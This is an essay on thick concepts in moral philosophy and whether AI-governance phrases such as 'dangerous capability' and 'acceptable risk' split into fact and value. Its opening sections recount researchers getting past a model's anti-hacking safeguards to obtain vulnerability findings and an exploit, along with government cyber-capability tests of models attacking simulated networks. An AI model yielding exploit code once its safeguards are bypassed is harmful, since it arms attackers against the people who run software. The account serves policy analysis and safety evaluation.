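# Thick concepts in AI governance: whether "dangerous capability", "meaningful uplift" and "acceptable risk" can be separated into facts and values

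## Thick concepts, facts and values, and the dispute over who should control AI

A thick concept describes a thing in some detail and evaluates it at the same time. Calling an act cruel, for example, condemns it and also reports that someone inflicted suffering and either did not care or enjoyed it. Moral philosophers have argued about such concepts since the middle of the twentieth century, largely over whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. The question now matters in practice because AI developers, testers and legislators decide which models to release, guard or restrict partly by using three phrases that look thick: "dangerous capability", "meaningful uplift" (uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it) and "acceptable risk". If each phrase has a factual part that can be separated out, a laboratory can measure that part and leave the evaluation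 to somebody else. If not, people with different values may go on disagreeing over the same test result, each convinced that the other has misread it.

Something close to this happened in June 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched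 both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes this as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

Neither side denied that the demonstration had worked. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that this was no ground for recalling a product. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, disagreed. He argued, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that only Fable's guardrails kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard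 to call anything but serious.

Part of this quarrel was factual. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. There were reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and nobody could be sure whether a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one. But Anthropic judged the demonstration by comparing its output with what other models already provided, while Sacks judged it by the barrier that had failed and what lay behind it. Even someone who had answered all the factual questions and knew everything about what the model did would still have to choose between these two standards to decide whether the capability was dangerous.

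It is unclear whose standard of seriousness prevailed when the government lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic had tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. These results could explain the decision, but by then Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Sacks had said from the start that he wanted the restriction gone once the company patched the hole, so each side got what it had asked for.

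### Thick and thin concepts

The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He adapted it from "thick description", which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had used for accounts of behavior that include people's intentions and the local meaning of what they do. Williams's concepts are evaluative, which a thick description need not be. The idea is older than the name, since R. M. Hare had already separated "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952.

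Thin concepts are the general evaluative ones, such as good, bad, right, wrong and ought. Someone who says that Max is good approves of Max but reveals almost nothing else about him. Someone who says that Max is courageous approves of him and also describes him as willing to face risk, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*. Similarly, calling an act selfish criticizes it and also describes it as putting oneself ahead of others, which many bad acts don't involve. Thick concepts aren't limited to morals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* includes "gullible", "banal", "shrewd" and "imprudent", and "imprudent" is probably closer to "acceptable risk" than "cruel" is.

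Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". They are guided by the world because whether they apply depends on how things are. For example, a speaker cannot correctly call a man a coward for running into a burning house to save a stranger. They guide action because, when they apply, someone typically has a reason to do something. "Dangerous capability" seems to fit this description. A model's behavior in tests bears on whether the phrase applies, and if it does, someone has a reason to withhold the model or add safeguards.

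The formula does not separate thick concepts from thin ones to everyone's satisfaction, because moral realists, who hold that there are objective truths about good and bad, think that the world guides thin concepts too. A second problem matters more for the vocabulary of risk, which is that plenty of plain descriptions also give people reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts "painful" as plausibly descriptive, and almost everyone has a reason to avoid pain. "Poisonous" is similar. Perhaps "dangerous" is too, since it reports a tendency to cause harm, and the reason to act comes from the fact that people do not want to be harmed. That a phrase moves people to act is therefore weak evidence that it is thick. It also matters whether evaluation helps to decide which cases the phrase covers. Philosophers disagree about this even for "cruel", because some hold that a thick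 concept has separable descriptive and evaluative components and others hold that it fuses them.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

In 1739–40, David Hume gave the classic reason for separating description from evaluation. On the usual reading, he held that nobody can validly derive an "ought" from an "is". The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain something the premises lack, and purely descriptive premises contain no evaluation or instruction. For example, the argument "This model can write working attacks on widely used software, so nobody should release it" is invalid as it stands. Adding the premise that nobody should release a model that can do this makes the argument valid, but that premise is itself an "ought".

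Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that thick terms break this rule, using "rude" as her example. Saying that a remark causes offense by indicating a lack of respect looks like a description. Yet anyone who accepts that description and denies that the remark was rude seems not to understand the word. Calling a remark rude also condemns it, so a condemnation follows from a description.

Hare replied that the same pattern of argument would also support unacceptable conclusions. His examples were ethnic slurs; later writers prefer words such as "lewd". Suppose that a certain dance is an overt sexual display. By Foot's reasoning, it is lewd and therefore bad in a certain way. But a person can consistently agree that the dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it. Such a person will avoid the word "lewd", or say it in a tone that cancels the disapproval. Foot's answer was that reluctance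 to use a word does not show that the word fails to apply. Somebody who dislikes the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum" is still talking about a prune. The dispute remains unsettled because it depends on whether the disapproval is part of the meaning of "rude" and "lewd" or only part of how people ordinarily use them.

In the June dispute, AI Village, like the reluctant speaker, accepted a description without the condemnation that others attached to it. The group, which has run public tests of AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacker conference, granted in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that models can inspect code and find flaws in it. But it called this ability "not inherently offensive", since people who defend software need it every day. Anyone who thinks that the step from description to condemnation is automatic needs to explain why it holds for this ability when it fails for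 "lewd".

### A distinction and a dichotomy

People can easily move from accepting Hume's gap to accepting a much stronger view, the fact-value dichotomy. The fact-value distinction is the modest claim that describing and evaluating differ, and that people can tell them apart for some purposes. The dichotomy adds that every statement is wholly factual or wholly evaluative, and that only factual statements can be objective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls roughly these two views the "weak" and "strong" distinctions, and uses "fact/value distinction" for the strong one.

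Hume's gap does not require the fact/value dichotomy. It is a claim about which inferences are valid, and it could hold even if values were a special kind of fact. The dichotomy also causes a problem when applied to thick terms. A. J. Ayer, who accepted it, treated words such as "hideous" and "virtue" as wholly evaluative. If "murder" is wholly evaluative too, there is a fact about whether a defendant killed someone but no fact about whether the defendant committed murder, and courts have been wrong to look for one. Hilary Putnam, the best-known critic of the dichotomy, still kept the distinction between facts and values.

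Three statements about an AI model show why this matters. The first is that Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. This result comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The network had no active defenders, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The second is that nobody should release such a model. The third is that the model has a dangerous capability.

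Someone who accepts the fact/value distinction but not the dichotomy can say that the first two differ in kind, that the third is mixed, and that a speaker can still be right or wrong about the third. Someone who accepts the dichotomy has to classify the third as either fact or value. If it is classified as a technical finding, experts may settle it by themselves, along with whatever values it carries. If it is classified as an expression of attitude, no test could count against it. A regulator should want neither result. But neither rejecting the dichotomy nor accepting the distinction settles whether the factual part of "dangerous capability" can be extracted.

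### Vague, ambiguous and dual-character terms

Words can also be vague or ambiguous, and these problems have different remedies. A vague term has no clear boundary. Nobody can say at what height a person becomes tall, but an airline that needs a rule can pick a number without anyone having to change their values. An ambiguous term, such as "bank", has several meanings, and the remedy is to ask which one the speaker intends.

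Dual-character terms are closer to thick ones. They have two standards, one descriptive and one evaluative, and a thing can meet either without the other. A woman who makes sculptures for a living is an artist by the descriptive standard, even if she cares nothing for the work. Another who has never sold a piece may be an artist by the evaluative standard, because she lives up to what an artist should be. "Cruel" can't be separated this way, because an act that causes no harm and isn't intended to cause any is not cruel even by an evaluative standard. Some philosophers doubt that dual-character terms are a separate kind and think that "artist" just has two related meanings.

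One term can have several of these features, and "dangerous capability" is certainly vague and may also be ambiguous. Perhaps Sacks meant "dangerous in itself" and Anthropic meant "more dangerous than what is already on the market", in which case they were talking past each other. Separating the two senses would not have ended the argument, because they would still have had to settle which sense justifies withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of users, and definitions can't settle that.

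### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

These phrases matter because companies and governments have written them, or similar ones, into rules. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities of its most advanced models call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

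A framework works through capability thresholds. The developer describes a level of ability in advance, tests each new model against it, and applies matching safeguards or restrictions if the model reaches it. OpenAI's framework, for instance, rates hacking ability as "High" or "Critical", with "Critical" reserved for models that can break into many well-protected real systems unaided, or do something comparably grave. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on tests using a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs with its safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) noted that AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. So a company and an outside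 tester can agree that a model has crossed a threshold, at least when the margin is that wide.

When a threshold attaches a consequence to calling a model "dangerous", a developer that wants to avoid the consequence has a motive to read the test results narrowly. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. The company then dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund report that part of its reasoning was that a burdensome consequence gives a developer an incentive not to declare that its model has reached the threshold.

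### The dispute over who should control advanced AI

The dispute over terms reflects a larger disagreement about who should control advanced AI. Some people want centralized control, where one or a few bodies make the decisions, such as a licensing agency or a single state-backed project. Others want control to stay decentralized, with many independent developers and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

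The main reason for centralizing control of AI is that a single release can give everyone a destructive ability at once, including criminals and hostile states. Competition increases this risk because a developer that holds back alone falls behind, and only an authority over all developers can change that.

The main reason for spreading control is that a government or company that is the only one with the most capable systems gains power over everyone else, and nobody can guarantee that it will use that power well. Defenders also need these tools, and AI Village argued that the June order took them from the people who patch the world's software.

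The same person can have both concerns. The narrator of *How scary is Claude Mythos*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected a disaster if criminals got access to Mythos Preview, but was also deeply uncomfortable that any company or government had unrestricted access to it.

People on different sides of the dispute often expect better measurement to settle it. IAPS is a policy institute that wants governments to treat models like Mythos as an urgent national security risk, and its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites test results. AI Village, on the other side of the dispute over the June order, asked for policy that is "technically grounded". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "grounded in technical facts".

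The hope is reasonable up to a point. When critics called the alarm over Mythos Preview hype, the research group Epoch AI pooled about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) split the dispute into two more precise questions and answered one. It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, but found the model's practical advantage at discovering new ones unclear.

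Anthropic has gone further and proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common severity scale for bypasses of a model's safeguards. The draft scores how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. All four criteria sound measurable, but a bypass scores low on the first whenever weaker models can already do the same thing, which was Anthropic's side of the argument with Sacks.

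## Whether description and evaluation can be separated within a thick concept

Philosophers have mostly debated this question using everyday words such as "rude", "lewd", "chaste" and "selfish". Separability is the view that such a concept has distinct descriptive and evaluative components, which can be separated at least in principle. According to inseparability, a thick concept fuses description and evaluation, so neither can be extracted.

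Asking whether description and evaluation can be separated within a thick concept raises several questions. One is whether some neutral description covers exactly the cases that the thick word covers. Another is whether the word's praise or blame helps determine which cases those are. A third is whether that praise or blame is part of the word's meaning at all. A philosopher can combine answers to these questions in different ways, and some of the best-known arguments settle less than they seem to.

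### From "causes offense" to "rude"

In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) opposed philosophers who thought that any moral argument could break down because each person decides which facts count for or against an action. She used the word "rude", which leaves people no such freedom. Suppose O is the claim that an act causes offense by indicating lack of respect, and R is the claim that the act is rude. A man grants O, denies R, and says that the really rude thing is to walk slowly up to a front door. He has stopped talking about rudeness rather than given a surprising opinion about it. Similarly, a man who says "I am sitting on a pile of hay" and cites the four wooden legs of his seat as evidence isn't talking about hay. The first man also couldn't fully behave like someone who finds slow walking rude. He could scold children for it, but he couldn't apologize for doing it himself, since he would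 have to admit that he had offended no one. Foot concluded that O entails R, even though O only describes the act and R condemns it.

Matti Eklund discusses a version of Hare's reply that uses the word "lewd". It joins two steps, one from "overt sexual display" to "lewd" and one from "lewd" to "bad in a certain way". A person can consistently call a dance an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it, so at least one step must fail. If "rude" works the same way, one of Foot's steps fails too.

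The reply is consistent with two views. On the first, a sexual display isn't lewd unless there is something bad about it, so the evaluation helps determine what the word covers. On the second, the display is lewd, but "lewd" does not strictly imply "bad", so the word has a neutral core and the disapproval comes from elsewhere. Hare held the second view. He conceded that English rarely has a neutral equivalent for a thick word, but thought that one is always possible and that speakers can improvise one with scare quotes or a tone of voice.

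Foot rejected the comparison with someone who says "dried plum" to avoid "prune", although both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cite her for it. She thought a person who has granted O cannot deny that an act is rude but can decline to say that it is. Declining differs from the prune case, she wrote, because "rude" belongs to a practice of praising and blaming, and a person might reject that practice. Such a person would not enter into arguments about etiquette at all, so the question of those arguments breaking down would not arise.

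This fits "lewd" rather well, since people who see nothing wrong with sexual display tend to opt out of discussions of lewdness. But the difficulty remains, because if a dance's sexual display entails that it is lewd, and lewdness entails badness, then the dance is bad whether or not anyone joins the discussion.

O may also not be enough for R, because how offensive a remark must be to count as rude seems to vary with the company and the occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unlikely that anyone can state what a thick word means in neutral terms that hold in every context.

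### McDowell's outsider

In 1981 John McDowell attacked the idea of the neutral core as part of an argument against non-cognitivism, the view that evaluations express attitudes rather than state facts. He thought non-cognitivists needed every evaluative concept to correspond to a neutral feature of the world that the attitude could be about.

Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes the central passage, in which McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue. Chastity will do as an example. An outsider watches the members of this community apply their word. She doesn't share their admiration for the people they call chaste, and McDowell sees no difficulty in that. But she also makes no attempt to understand the admiration. Could she learn to predict which new people and acts the community will call chaste? McDowell's argument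 then runs as follows:

1. If a thick term comes apart into a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases, plus an evaluation, then an outsider could master the term's use without grasping its evaluative point.
2. No outsider could do that.
3. Therefore the term does not come apart in this way.

To master a term, the outsider has to apply it correctly to new cases and notice her own mistakes, not just memorize past cases.

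The argument depends mostly on the claim that an outsider who doesn't grasp the evaluative point of a thick word could not learn to predict its use. McDowell supports this claim mainly by asking whether the contrary is plausible. Bernard Williams, who took up the argument in 1985, accepted that an observant anthropologist can learn to predict the word's use without sharing the values behind it, but he thought the anthropologist must at least grasp its evaluative point in imagination.

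Hare thought that an outsider who does not share the values behind a thick concept could still predict how others will use it. In 1997 he described a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness but can recognize the qualities that other people call kind. This person meets somebody with slightly different but very similar qualities, and predicts that people who value kindness will call this one kind too. Hare thought the prediction was easy and found the argument that an outsider could not make it "very weak".

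Blomberg thinks Hare missed McDowell's point, because McDowell never said the outsider must share the community's values. In his view, Hare also assumed what McDowell doubted, that a person with no feeling for kindness can see which new qualities are "very like" the old ones. But Blomberg also complains that McDowell's side has never explained what it means to grasp an evaluative point in imagination, if this is neither sharing the values nor having a neutral equivalent of the word. He ends with two opposed intuitions and puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare's claim must hold for every thick term, while McDowell needs only one exception.

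That verdict seems fair. Fieldwork is unlikely to settle the dispute, because anthropologists try to understand the people they study, while McDowell's outsider is defined as someone who does not.

Simon Blackburn, himself a non-cognitivist, gave a different answer. He accepted that an outsider could not master some evaluative words, such as "funny", and said there is no reason to expect all funny things to share a neutral feature. He didn't think this harmed non-cognitivism. He thought "cruel" and "courageous" were different, because people who use these words to influence each other need to know what sort of fact to mention. If Blackburn is right, no single answer fits all thick terms.

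### Descriptive Equivalence and Shapelessness

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McDowell's argument is against Descriptive Equivalence, the claim that for every thick term some purely non-evaluative description covers exactly the same cases. If such a description existed, an outsider could learn it and use it to follow insiders' use of the term. So if there is a thick term that no outsider could master in this way, Descriptive Equivalence is false. Many writers have read the argument as a case for Inseparability, but that reading goes too far.

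Getting from there to Inseparability requires a further premise, that Separability entails Descriptive Equivalence. On this premise, anyone who thinks a thick term has two components must also think that the descriptive component alone determines which cases the term covers. But there's no general reason why one of two components should determine this by itself. The phrase "expensive wine" plainly has two parts, and a person who can recognize wine but has no idea of prices will never learn to apply it. Nobody would infer from this that the phrase's meaning can't be separated into parts. "Selfish" may be like this, with badness in the place of expense.

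The argument can also apply to people who accept Inseparability. "Water" and "H2O" cover the same stuff although neither concept contains the other. Likewise, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a philosopher could hold that "chaste" has no parts and also that some neutral description happens to cover the same cases. This combination would be unusual but consistent, and an outsider could use the description just as well as if "chaste" did have parts.

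Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have learned it by reflecting on the word "water". In the same way, somebody might one day discover a neutral description that fits every cruel act, even though it is no part of what "cruel" means. McDowell's second premise has to exclude this possibility, so his supporters need Shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative term covers share no unifying pattern that anyone could state without evaluation.

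It is hard to say what cruel acts have in common, and what painful acts that aren't cruel lack, without using the idea of cruelty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* repeats Margaret Little's examples of this. Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap hurts more than a missing invitation, but the doctor who performs it is not cruel.

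But the same difficulty arises for non-evaluative words. The supplement gives the example of "pain": there may be no way to say what the pains of all creatures have in common without using the concept of pain. So the lack of a formula for "cruel" does not show that evaluation is what unites cruel acts. Supporters also argue that Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, but this can persuade only people who already believe that she fails. Blackburn argued against Shapelessness that a word is easier to teach and learn when its cases share a pattern, so most thick words probably have one.

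### Analyses that keep two parts

The most promising separabilist analyses accept that the description alone does not determine which cases a thick term covers. The simplest is Stephan Burton's, from 1992. On his analysis, calling an act selfish means that it is bad in a certain way, "in virtue of some particular instance of" putting oneself first. A cruder analysis would be "gives priority to oneself, and is therefore bad". But if the badness always followed from the description, the description would cover exactly the selfish acts, and McDowell's outsider could track them.

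The words "some particular instance of" allow that many acts of putting oneself first are not bad and therefore not selfish. Suppose someone can either take a benefit or let two other people each have the same benefit. Taking it may not be selfish, but it may well be if seven people would lose out. It can also matter whether money or emotional support is at stake. These details are not part of the meaning of "selfish", but they help to settle whether a given case of self-priority is bad. On this analysis, an outsider who can spot self-priority will therefore pick out too many acts and have no means of narrowing them down, even though the descriptive and evaluative parts are distinct.

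Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka added two patterns in 2009. In one, the meaning of the term specifies only a general type of property. On their account, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain unspecified distributive properties that make any distribution with them good. This would explain how an egalitarian and someone who believes in rewarding effort can share the concept of justice, as a matter of who gets what, while disagreeing about which properties make a distribution good and so about which taxes are just.

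The other pattern suits virtues and vices, and it puts a second evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is, roughly, a good act in which a person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, and any act with this property is good because of it. Identifying such acts requires a view about which goals are worth the danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this analysis also explains how courage differs from foolhardiness, since both involve facing risk for a cause, but only courage requires the cause to be good enough.

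Burton's analysis leaves it unclear what determines which further details matter. If the only guide is a speaker's existing sense of what counts as selfish, the analysis uses the concept it was supposed to explain. Elstein and Hurka do better, because on their account the relevant details are the ones that make the thing good or bad, which a person can judge without the thick word. But they offered their analyses as sketches. Separabilists generally reply that the lack of a finished analysis proves little, since existing languages may lack the words for one. This reply is reasonable, but it makes Separability hard to refute.

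These separabilists concede to McDowell that evaluation helps determine which cases a thick term covers. They disagree with inseparabilists about the kind of judgment a speaker has to make when the description doesn't settle whether the term applies. Elstein and Hurka think it is a judgment about good and bad in general, which the speaker could state separately and defend, while inseparabilists think it is a judgment about selfishness or cruelty that can't be broken down any further.

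Inseparabilists then have to explain how a concept without parts can both describe and evaluate. Jonathan Dancy suggests that thick concepts bear on action without further explanation. A speaker has to mention a fact such as someone's thirst to explain why water matters, but nobody needs to explain why courage matters. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare "brutal" and "bad" with "red" and "colored". Red is a way of being colored, but no second property can be added to "colored" to get "red", and they think brutality is a way of being bad in the same sense. The comparison is imperfect, because an act can be both brutal and selfish, while nothing can be red and yellow all over. Red things are also always colored, whereas many philosophers think that a little rudeness is sometimes called for and not bad at all.

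Blackburn also argued that people need Separability to criticize thick concepts. His example was men who call adult women "cute" and admire them for looking childlike and unthreatening. A critic wants to say that the women may look this way but that this is no reason to admire them, which seems to require separating the description from the evaluation. An inseparabilist can still allow that "cute" implies some neutral facts about a person's appearance, as long as those facts are not all of its descriptive content. The critic can then accept those facts and deny that they make the admiration appropriate.

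### Whether the evaluation belongs to the meaning

The analyses of Burton and of Elstein and Hurka, like inseparabilist views, put the evaluation into the meaning of the thick term. Pekka Väyrynen thinks they are all mistaken. (He also wrote the Stanford encyclopedia's entry, so its account of the debate comes from a participant.) On his view, someone who calls a show lewd mainly asserts that the word applies to the show. The disapproval is a background implication, which listeners pick up because they know that people who use "lewd" mostly disapprove of the things they apply it to. Väyrynen describes the evaluation as normally "not at issue", though it comes to be at issue when someone challenges it.

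He and his opponents argue over which sentences sound acceptable. The best evidence that the evaluation is part of the meaning comes from sentences such as "That was cruel, and not bad in any way", which sound contradictory. The obvious explanation is that they are contradictions, but a sentence can sound contradictory for other reasons. "I regret joining the party, and I never joined it" sounds just as bad, and many linguists would say that "regret" presupposes the joining without asserting it.

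Väyrynen's main evidence comes from people who object to a word. People who see nothing good in sexual restraint, and therefore dislike "chaste", won't say "Isolde is chaste". They are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste", to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" or to say "If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan". None of the last three sentences asserts that she is chaste. If the praise were part of what "chaste" asserts, it should disappear from them, as other asserted content does. The objectors seem to hear the praise anyway, and background implications typically survive in negations, questions and conditionals.

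Brent Kyle, who wrote the Internet encyclopedia's article, explains the reluctance differently. Just as saying that someone isn't happy suggests that they are unhappy, "Isolde isn't chaste" suggests that she is unchaste, which an objector doesn't want to imply. The question and the conditional treat it as possible that she is chaste. If "chaste" means in part that restraint is good, objectors think that nobody can be chaste, so they have a reason to avoid these sentences too. Kyle needs two explanations and Väyrynen only one, which counts somewhat in Väyrynen's favor, but only if the sentences all convey the same evaluation, and that is open to doubt.

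A second group of examples suggests that speakers can set the evaluation aside. Eklund imagines someone saying that they enjoyed a carnival but that it wasn't lewd, and that they hope it will be next year. The remark makes sense, and the speaker isn't hoping for a worse carnival. Those who think the meaning of "lewd" includes a negative evaluation have to say that the speaker isn't using the word literally or that the remark is odd, though many people don't hear it as odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that intuitions about such sentences may be less firm, and less widely shared, than either side would like.

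Väyrynen cannot treat the evaluation as a conversational implicature, which is a suggestion that the listener works out from what the speaker said. A person who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" suggests that she isn't coming, but she can withdraw the suggestion without awkwardness by adding "but I'll be there". Speakers can't withdraw the criticism in "selfish" so directly. "That was selfish, but I don't mean that it was bad in any way" sounds wrong to most people. So Väyrynen needs an implication that resists direct withdrawal but can be withdrawn indirectly, as in the carnival example. This combination looks invented to fit the case, although the things that speakers take for granted when they say "regret" behave in much the same way.

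His examples also weaken the parallel with slurs that Hare started from. Some people accept the claim that Isolde "can be truthfully and neutrally described as being chaste", whether or not chastity is good. The sentence sounds notably worse with an ethnic slur in place of "chaste", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The contempt in a slur is probably harder to separate from the word than the praise in "chaste" is, so the argument against Foot is safer with "lewd".

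### Experiments on taking the evaluation back

Philosophers relied on their own intuitions for these judgments until Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter asked other people. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021), they recruited 868 native English speakers online, taught them what it means to contradict oneself, and excluded 89 who failed the test questions. The remaining 779 read sentences in which a speaker called Sally said something and then took part of it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." They rated whether Sally had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

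Each participant saw one of seven groups of sentences. Four groups applied thick terms, either negative (cowardly, cruel, manipulative, rude, selfish, vicious) or positive (compassionate, courageous, friendly, generous, honest, virtuous), to either a person's behavior or character. The other three groups were for comparison. In one, the speaker took back something that her words strictly entail, such as that a couch is a piece of furniture. In the other two, she took back a conversational implicature, either one that arises in most contexts, as when "some of the cookies" suggests "not all of them", or one that depends on the occasion, as when "there is the door" suggests that the listener should leave.

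| What the speaker took back | Mean contradiction rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| A strict entailment | 7.33 |
| The criticism in a negative term, about behavior | 7.29 |
| The criticism in a negative term, about character | 7.21 |
| The praise in a positive term, about character | 6.22 |
| The praise in a positive term, about behavior | 5.98 |
| An implicature that arises in most contexts | 3.04 |
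| An implicature that depends on the occasion | 2.70 |

The ratings for thick terms should have been close to 3 if the evaluation were an ordinary implicature, and should have matched the ratings for entailments if it were strictly part of the meaning. With positive and negative terms pooled, they averaged 6.64 for behavior and 6.72 for character, less than a point below the entailments and more than three and a half points above the implicatures. Willemsen and Reuter concluded that the results favor the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning.

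The small gap below the entailments is hard to interpret because there were only four entailment sentences and their scores varied. The one about a widow scored 8.14, while the one in which Sally calls something a lake but takes back that it consists of water scored only 6.10. The behavior sentences with "cruel" (8.05), "rude" (7.65) and "selfish" (6.80) all scored higher than the lake sentence.

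Willemsen and Reuter predicted and found a difference between negative and positive thick terms, which existing theories gave no reason to expect. Every negative term scored higher than its positive counterpart, and the negative terms alone were statistically indistinguishable from strict entailments. "Honest", at 5.12 for behavior, was the easiest to separate from its praise. An earlier experiment with 205 participants had found the same pattern, with averages of 7.17 for negative terms and 5.81 for positive ones. In *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), Willemsen and Reuter concluded from this that speakers can cancel the praise in positive terms. That conclusion was too strong, since 5.81 is above the middle of the scale and about two points higher than the implicatures scored in the same experiment.

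They tested three explanations of the difference. One was that the negative terms they had picked were stronger, but when 399 people rated how good or bad the terms were, the positive terms were rated stronger. Another was that people can easily think of cases in which honesty or courage goes wrong, and so can make sense of a speaker who withholds the praise, but find it hard to imagine cruelty going right. To make such cases less likely to come to mind, they asked 212 people how natural it sounds to say "courageous, but good" or "rude, but bad". The positive version still sounded more natural (3.81 against 2.71), and they took this as evidence against the explanation. But "courageous, but good" may sound better because courage can go wrong, and the result would then support the explanation.

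In 2020 they preferred a social explanation, that people may be stricter about negative words because using them loosely can damage someone's reputation. In the last study, 190 people rated how far they agreed that a speaker who didn't mean to evaluate should not have used the word. Agreement was higher for negative terms (6.9 against 5.8). If some participants answered "she contradicts herself" partly to reprimand Sally, the ratings for negative terms are too high, and the best evidence that the evaluation is part of the meaning is weaker.

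In 2021 Willemsen and Reuter were more cautious, saying they had no evidence for or against the idea that social norms had raised the contradiction ratings. They also found that participants took longer over positive terms, 7.49 seconds against 6.60 in the sentences about behavior, as if they were searching for cases in which the praise fails. But the difference also appeared in the sentences about character, where such cases should be scarce because an honest character is nearly always a good thing. *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) describes another possible factor, the use of positive moral terms to mark an action as morally unimpressive. If people are used to hearing such faint praise, they might find the praise in "honest" easier to take back.

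The experiments count against the idea that the evaluation is an ordinary conversational implicature, but they would not decide between the main views even if somebody explained the difference completely. Willemsen and Reuter say that their results are compatible with Inseparability, and also with views on which speakers presuppose the evaluation or convey it by a convention separate from what they assert. They list Väyrynen among the defenders of implicature, but he denies that the evaluation is an implicature, and his view predicts that directly withdrawing the evaluation will sound bad.

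The choice of words also matters, because the experimenters left out terms connected with religion and sexual morals to avoid evaluations that many people reject. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded "lewd" and "chaste", which supply most of Väyrynen's evidence. They also tested only direct withdrawals, not sentences like the one about the carnival.

### What each view leaves for a factual core

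For anyone who wants a purely factual core, whether a thick term has separable parts matters less than whether the evaluation helps determine which cases the term covers. Suppose a psychologist wants to count the selfish acts in an office over a month without judging anyone.

If Hare is right, some neutral description covers exactly the selfish acts, though nobody has produced one. A researcher who found it could train assistants who have no feelings about selfishness to count selfish acts. Their counts would match the verdicts of ordinary speakers without requiring any value judgments.

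If Burton or Elstein and Hurka are right, she can still count the acts in which people put themselves first. This count will include every selfish act and many harmless ones, such as taking a lunch break. To pick out the selfish acts, she has to decide which were bad, and a colleague with different values will decide differently. But she can report the two steps separately, so a reader who rejects her values can keep the count and redo the second step.

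If description and evaluation are inseparable, she can still make the same first count, because inseparabilists generally accept that a selfish act must involve giving oneself priority. But she cannot present the second step as a general judgment of good and bad applied to neutral data, because she and her assistants have to judge selfishness itself. To do that, they need to understand, at least in imagination, why people object to it. The natural check on their verdicts is whether other people who understand the word agree. They can still get a case wrong, for instance by overlooking that someone had asked permission.

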